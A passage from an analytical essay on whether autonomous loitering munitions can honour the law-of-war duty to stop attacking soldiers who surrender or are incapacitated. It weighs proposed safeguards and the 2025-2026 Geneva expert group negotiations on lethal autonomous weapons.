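Wood would probably not excuse them either. He says that a weapon's limitations don't excuse anyone and only determine where people may use it. Earlier in the article he writes that combatants "(or combat systems)" must be able to recognize and respond to a surrender. They must also either be able to recognize that an enemy is incapacitated or be unable to attack him unless he clearly is not. These requirements are much stricter than the comparison with the pilot suggests, and a munition that senses only heat and metal does not meet them.

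He also proposes weighing military necessity against proportionality when an autonomous weapon cannot reliably recognize the wounded. But the proportionality rule he quotes limits incidental harm to civilians. A and B are not civilians, and the munition would strike them as its targets, not incidentally while attacking something else. Wood defends a similar mistake involving civilians by saying that the attacker directs his drone at an enemy command center, so any civilians it mistakes for soldiers die incidentally. The officer's patrol has no command center. He sent the munition to attack armed men wherever it found them. Article 41 may excuse a mistake that nobody could have been expected to avoid, but it doesn't let an army accept the deaths of people who have surrendered in exchange for a military gain.

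### Mines

Mines are a better comparison for those who would let a weapon operate long after launch, because mines can wait for months and some are still legal. According to Sparrow, modern anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines discriminate well between military and civilian targets, and the law of war does not prohibit them even though they can't recognize surrender.

Critics can point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and that the Hague Convention of 1907 forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Sparrow therefore doubts that the analogy with mines will settle the question.

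How a mine works explains some of this difference. An anti-tank mine stays in place until a tank drives over it. A crew that surrenders usually stops the tank and climbs out, which tends to keep them away from the mine. Wounded men get no such protection from an anti-personnel mine, which may go off when they try to crawl away. A loitering munition is worse for them in one respect, because it searches for people and will find a wounded man even if he lies completely still. The rules on land mines also call for precautions such as fencing and monitoring the minefield, but nobody can fence off the airspace where a loitering munition flies.

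The American CAPTOR mine, which releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, is arguably an autonomous weapon by modern definitions. Sparrow thinks it was very unlikely to strike a crew that had surrendered, since it was designed to attack only submerged submarines and a surrendering crew usually surfaces. The comparison with mines therefore gives some support to long patrols against targets that have to stop or surface to surrender, but much less to patrols against infantry.

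### Denying quarter

Sparrow's second objection is that launching such a weapon with little human control over it afterward may violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. Soldiers who want to surrender may have no opportunity to do so, because the weapon will not detect their attempt, and the person who launched it knew this or should have known.

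That person need not want anyone to die after surrendering, and may sincerely wish that his weapon were better. Sparrow says that the objection therefore depends on how we understand the ban. The officer has not violated it if it only forbids intentionally denying the enemy any chance to surrender, but he may have if it also requires armies to safeguard that chance. Armies usually have no duty to offer the enemy an explicit chance to surrender before they attack, which gives some support to the narrower reading. Sparrow credits this point to Stephen Coleman.

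The ICRC says that using a weapon against people when it cannot recognize surrender or incapacity may violate the ban, depending on the circumstances. It is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale use, because many strikes on people who are already *hors de combat* could leave no survivors. Wood largely agrees, saying in a footnote that an autonomous weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy fighter would be unlawful. Any autonomous weapon therefore arguably needs at least a minimal ability to recognize people who are *hors de combat*, unless its user avoids the problem another way, such as by limiting it to a single strike so that it cannot hit the wounded again.

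This footnote raises a problem for Wood's own command center example. An attacker can bomb the building and kill everyone inside, including up to ten civilians, or send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and, less reliably, weapons. The drone would sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle, but Wood expects it to kill only three to five civilians, so he concludes that the attacker should choose it. He also expects it to kill every soldier in the building.

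The bomb kills all the soldiers at once, so none of them could surrender after the attack began. The drone has to shoot them one after another. A uniformed clerk down the corridor has time to raise her hands after the first shots, and the drone as Wood describes it would shoot her anyway. By the standard in his footnote, the attacker would have to give the drone some means of recognizing her surrender or use the drone differently.

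The ban on denying quarter gives B less protection. If the officer's munition carries one warhead, it can kill only one of the three men, which leaves two survivors. B's protection then comes from Article 41. The ban becomes more relevant if the officer launches two hundred such munitions at the same stretch of front.

### What remains open after launch

Sparrow is undecided about the long leash. If the chance of striking someone who has surrendered is low enough, he thinks it may be ethical for the person who launches the weapon to accept responsibility for that possibility. But his intuition is still against releasing a weapon that could hit someone months later even if they had surrendered by then.

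The intuition may arise partly because the word "tragedy" fits the long leash less well. The torpedo captain saw no sign that the ship's crew would surrender, and if they did, it would be bad luck. Under the invented rates, an army that launches two hundred munitions, each striking at about the third hour, should expect to hit about ten protected people. It can't identify them in advance, but it can hardly call their deaths bad luck when it has already included them in its calculations.

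Before launch, the officer can adopt the rule that the munition must not attack anyone who surrenders, and he can decide how much risk of breaking that rule he will accept. Both decisions concern everyone who might be in the patrol area. He cannot settle whether B has surrendered, because at launch B has not done so and may never do so. Even if the officer knew that exactly one in twenty of the soldiers the munition would find in the third hour would be protected, he would not know whether B was one of them.

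Better planning can't make a munition with a fixed target profile pass the surrender test. The officer could choose a quieter stretch of front or a shorter patrol, and fewer people would end up in B's position. But B needs the attack to stop in response to his raised hands, and the officer made his last decision three hours before B raised them.

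## Ways to keep the duty to stop in force

B could survive if a person made another decision after the officer's, if the munition itself recognized his surrender, or if armies kept such munitions away from places where soldiers surrender or get hurt. The main proposals use one or more of these methods. In 2015, Sparrow examined four proposals: permission from a human controller, limits on targets and munitions, surrender beacons, and use only in certain kinds of combat. He argued that none was likely to succeed entirely.

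### A person approves every attack

Under this rule the munition finds a possible target, sends an operator a picture and waits for permission to strike. It is no longer an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack without further human action. The operator has to recognize surrender or incapacity, and could spare both A and B if the picture was clear enough to show A's condition.

Requiring an operator's permission to attack protects people better than supervision, in which an operator watches and may call off an attack. If the enemy jams the link, a munition that needs permission holds its fire, so A and B survive, and so does C. A supervised munition attacks anyone who fits its target profile unless its makers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact. An army that wants to keep fighting under jamming therefore has a reason to choose supervision, even though an operator who has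 lost the link can't protect anyone.

The operator's approval can also go out of date. If the munition needs forty seconds to reach B after approval, B can surrender in that time. The operator has to keep watching and be able to stop the munition until just before impact.

Requiring approval takes operators' time as well as communications. If one operator handles twenty munitions and each sends six approval requests an hour, the operator has thirty seconds for each request. That is probably enough time to notice raised hands, but it may not be enough to decide whether a man lying half under a bush is unconscious. Some operators have also apparently seen a surrender and fired anyway.

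States argued about a weaker requirement at the last session of the Geneva expert group, which ended on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records part of the debate. Ireland had proposed that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain able to act on that judgment while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It cited air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

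Singapore's example works well for incoming missiles, but a missile cannot surrender. A munition circling over a trench can usually wait for an answer, though it may have no communications link.

Norway replied that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway also objected to a draft sentence that seemed to make a judgment before activation sufficient. It said this would not always be enough, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 "requires reassessment as circumstances change". Pakistan worried that a state could meet its obligation by deciding in good faith, before an attack, that a weapon would comply with the law, even if the state had no means of restraining the weapon afterward. The officer in the gun crew example is in this position.

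Israel took nearly the opposite view. It said that people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon, and that the law does not require a human determination for each use. On this view, the officer had done everything required of him before the shell landed.

Norway's wording would help B only if the law requires someone to reassess an attack for the sake of soldiers as well as civilians, and lawyers could dispute that it does. The wording also would not require a person to approve each strike, and the ICRC did not ask for that. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

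### Attacking machines, or people who are firing

John Canning, an engineer who worked for the US Navy, proposed that autonomous weapons target the enemy's equipment and leave it to humans to decide whether to target the enemy's soldiers.

Uncrewed equipment, such as a drone or a missile, has nobody aboard who could surrender or be wounded, so a weapon attacking it would hardly ever need to recognize a reason to stop. Limiting the munition to such targets would protect A and B from it completely, but the army using it would lose a weapon against infantry.

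The duty to stop is harder to keep in force for crewed equipment. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. It contrasts these with objects that become targets only because of how they are used. A tank remains a military objective throughout a patrol, but an army may borrow a civilian bus to carry troops and return it before the strike.

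But a tank's crew can surrender or become incapacitated without the tank's status changing. A munition designed to detect tanks will strike one whose crew are climbing out with their hands up as readily as one that is firing. The restriction therefore protects civilians a good deal more than it protects crews. An attacker might also evade it when targeting infantry. If the munition's target were A's rifle and not A, the explosion would still kill him, because the rifle is lying beside him.

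A different rule would let the weapon attack people only while they are firing. A person who is firing is committing a hostile act, so Article 41 does not protect him, however badly he is hurt. A weapon that struck only people who were firing at the moment of impact would therefore never attack anyone *hors de combat*, and it would not need to detect surrender.

A munition that attacks only people who are firing would spare A and B, who have both stopped, but it would also spare a man who was reloading or carrying ammunition, because it responds to firing rather than to surrender. It would also make mistakes. A soldier may fire his last round and raise his hands while the munition is diving, and a sensor that locates a muzzle flash may attribute it to the wrong man in a crowded trench. Enemy troops could also maneuver freely as long as they did not shoot, which is a military disadvantage.

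### Beacons and emblems

A surrender beacon would be a small transmitter that a soldier switches on to surrender. The munition would receive the signal, check it against an agreed code and exclude the sender from attack. Receiving a message would be much easier than interpreting a gesture.

B would be safe if he had a beacon and could reach the switch, but A could not press anything. A device that monitored A's body and switched itself on when he lost consciousness might protect him, though it would also reveal his position. It would have to distinguish a wounded man from a sleeping one, or armies could use it to protect whole barracks at night.

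Many soldiers would not have the device. Insurgents have no supply system that could issue it, and a commander who fears desertion has little reason to hand out equipment for surrendering. The opposing sides would also have to agree on the code, probably before the war. The ICRC points out that states do not even agree on what the white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

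A beacon is also easy to misuse, because a unit could leave its transmitters on while it fought. The weapon would need a way to withdraw protection from anyone who then committed a hostile act, which brings back part of the recognition problem. If the enemy jams the beacon's radio bands, the weapon may not receive a genuine signal.

An army with munitions that detect surrender beacons might start to treat the absence of a signal as proof that nobody has surrendered. Article 41 does not allow this, because it protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender in some other way, whether or not he carries a transmitter.

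Machine-readable emblems, like those proposed in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suit people and places whose status changes slowly, such as medics, ambulances and field hospitals. They would protect a wounded soldier once a medic had reached him and marked the spot, but not in the minutes before that.

In all these cases the system recognizes one agreed sign of the reason to stop. Its behavior would depend on whether a soldier with a working beacon had surrendered, but it would be no better than before at recognizing surrender by anyone else.

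### Where surrender is rare or easy to see

A military can also restrict autonomous weapons to combat where the duty to stop seldom arises. The best example is a weapon that attacks only submerged submarines, since crews normally surface to surrender. The ICRC adds that a weapon looking for the signature of a particular class of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

Such a weapon does not recognize surrender. The rule against attacking anything on the surface was set before launch, and it protects the crew once they surface. This is better than a rule that ignores what the crew do, because surfacing is also how they would signal surrender to a human captain. The rule fails if damage prevents the submarine from surfacing, or if everyone aboard is incapacitated under water.

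The restriction barely limits a navy, which wants to attack submarines when they are submerged anyway. It would limit an army far more. Soldiers would have to give up using autonomous weapons against infantry, because trenches and towns are where people surrender and are wounded in large numbers. The restriction would protect A and B only by keeping the munition away from them.

### Shorter patrols and fewer strikes

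The expert group's drafts have included limits on the duration and area of a patrol, and on how many attacks a weapon may make before a person has to authorize more. In the earlier invented example, fit soldiers become *hors de combat* at a rate of 2% an hour. Soldiers who are already *hors de combat* leave the area at 10% an hour, and fit soldiers replace them. At those rates, shortening a patrol from three hours to thirty minutes would reduce the share of soldiers who are protected at the end of the patrol from about 5% to about 1%.

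That calculation assumes everyone was fit to fight at launch. If the officer replaces one three-hour patrol with six half-hour patrols and never looks at the ground between them, most of the men wounded during the first are still lying there during the sixth. By the end of the sixth patrol, about 5% of the soldiers in the area are protected, the same share as after one long patrol. Shorter patrols help only if someone checks the area before each launch and acts on what he finds. A smaller area makes that check easier.

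A limit of one strike per patrol would also keep a munition from hitting people it had just wounded. At the September session, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the number of engagements, which he had dropped from the text. Norway said that requiring some kind of reauthorization after a set number of engagements would be a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with its commander's intent.

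These limits on time and area make the munition less likely to encounter a protected person, but they do not help it recognize one. They protect A and B equally because they take no account of what either man does. With a two-hour limit, the munition would have left before the shell hit the gun crew, but with a four-hour limit it would have been overhead. The limits also reduce endurance, which is the reason armies buy loitering munitions. No draft has fixed a number of hours or square kilometers, and the ICRC acknowledged in Geneva that the measures are framed in general terms.

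### A recognizer that can only stop an attack

Software that detects surrender or incapacity could be used only to cancel attacks, as in Galliott and Scholz's minimally-just weapon. People who surrender would benefit more than people who are unconscious, because raised hands are easier to detect than unconsciousness.

A variant would refer doubtful cases to an operator instead of canceling the attack. This needs much less communication than having the operator approve every strike. In the earlier example, a weapon assesses 1,000 people, 20 of them protected, and its recognizer flags 95% of the protected people and 2% of the rest. The operator would review about 39 people instead of 1,000, but would not see the one protected person the recognizer missed.

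Referral also lets designers make the recognizer more sensitive. Commanders want fewer alarms when a false one means losing a target, but with referral a false alarm only means that an operator spends half a minute looking at a picture. Suppose the recognizer now flags 99% of protected people and 20% of lawful targets. The operator reviews about 216 cases, which takes a little under two hours, and the recognizer misses only one protected person in every 5,000 people assessed.

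| | Approve every attack | Refer, cautious setting | Refer, sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the operator reviews | 1,000 | about 39 | about 216 |
| Time at 30 seconds each | over 8 hours | about 20 minutes | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Protected people the operator never sees | 0 | 1 | 0.2 on average |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a test showing that a recognizer could reach them. The ICRC doubts that one could. It notes that a soldier laying down his weapon to raise his hands and one about to shoulder his weapon may look similar in sensor data.

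The designers must also decide what the munition does about a flagged person when the link is down. If it attacks, the recognizer protects no one under jamming. If it holds fire, it spares a fifth of the lawful targets at the sensitive setting, and enemy soldiers can easily save themselves by faking surrender. An operator may also come to assume that anyone the software has not flagged is a lawful target.

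Of all the proposals, referral comes closest to having the system itself respond to the reason to stop. The munition detects signs that someone may be protected, and a person decides whether they are. If nobody can answer, the decision depends entirely on how good the munition's recognizer is.

### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people, whatever their sensors can do. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase comes almost word for word from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The proposal also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", which would clearly include one that follows Sparrow's rule of heat plus gun.

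The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, criminals and armed groups might acquire them.

The ban would protect both A and B from the munition but not from other weapons. Infantry or a piloted drone might attack instead, and then a person would have to recognize the surrender and choose to respect it. The ban would also rule out any future munition that recognized surrender better than pilots do. The ban's defenders can reply that armies would not wait for such a munition, and that a rule based on the kind of target is easier to check than one based on the software's error rate.

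The ban's wording leaves some hard cases. A munition that looks for armored vehicles will usually kill the people inside, but its target profile represents a vehicle. It is unclear whether the profile of a munition that looks only for rifles represents a person. The ban would have to cover that munition, because otherwise an army could target soldiers by their equipment.

A ban also binds only the states that stay in it. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported in March 2026 that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because of threats from Russia. Armies that expect to face a larger invading force have the strongest reasons to want weapons that stop infantry without risking their own soldiers.

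### Where states stand

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), does not mention people who are *hors de combat* or canceling an attack. It specifically prohibits making civilians the object of attack by these weapons, but it has no matching prohibition for soldiers who have surrendered or been disabled. In the draft, only a general clause covers them, under which "LAWS may only be used in accordance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Because that law includes Article 41 and the custom behind it, the omission does not remove anyone's protection, but the draft gives B no additional protection.

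Under the measure closest to a duty to stop, states should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroyed itself after eight hours would satisfy the measure even if nobody could stop it in the third hour.

According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and contained no ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed draft safeguards under which only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and people could deactivate or neutralize the weapon. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, because lawful updates might occur within limits people had set in advance.

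After the group adopted its final report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the result for delegates preparing the Review Conference, which would decide on further work. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, he said that the agreed elements included a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. Earlier drafts had put human judgment first, in the phrase "human judgement and control". Israel had welcomed the new order because it thought the old one suggested continuous human control, while Norway had been skeptical of the change. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

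Some states joined the consensus on the understanding that it changed nothing. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control. It added that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Israel holds that existing law is sufficient.

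These objections are partly right about the narrow question of surrender. The rule protecting A and B already exists, and a new treaty that merely repeated it would not help them. But the opponents assume that states will apply the old rule to the new weapons in roughly the same way, and the Geneva debate shows that they do not. Norway and Israel disagree about whether a judgment before launch can be enough, and whether the officer acted lawfully depends on the answer.

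Other states want to go further. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states ready to start negotiations based on the group's text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to A News, the ICRC put the number of states behind that call at 163. Resolutions of 2023 and 2024 had already affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. States that support negotiations may still disagree about what a treaty should contain, including whether to adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

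The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 after overnight talks. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding commitments. Since the Convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

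In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere if the talks failed. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A separate treaty could include the ban on targeting people and an explicit duty to keep the means of calling off an attack, because states outside the negotiations could not veto them. It would not protect a soldier in B's position from a munition belonging to a state that had not joined.
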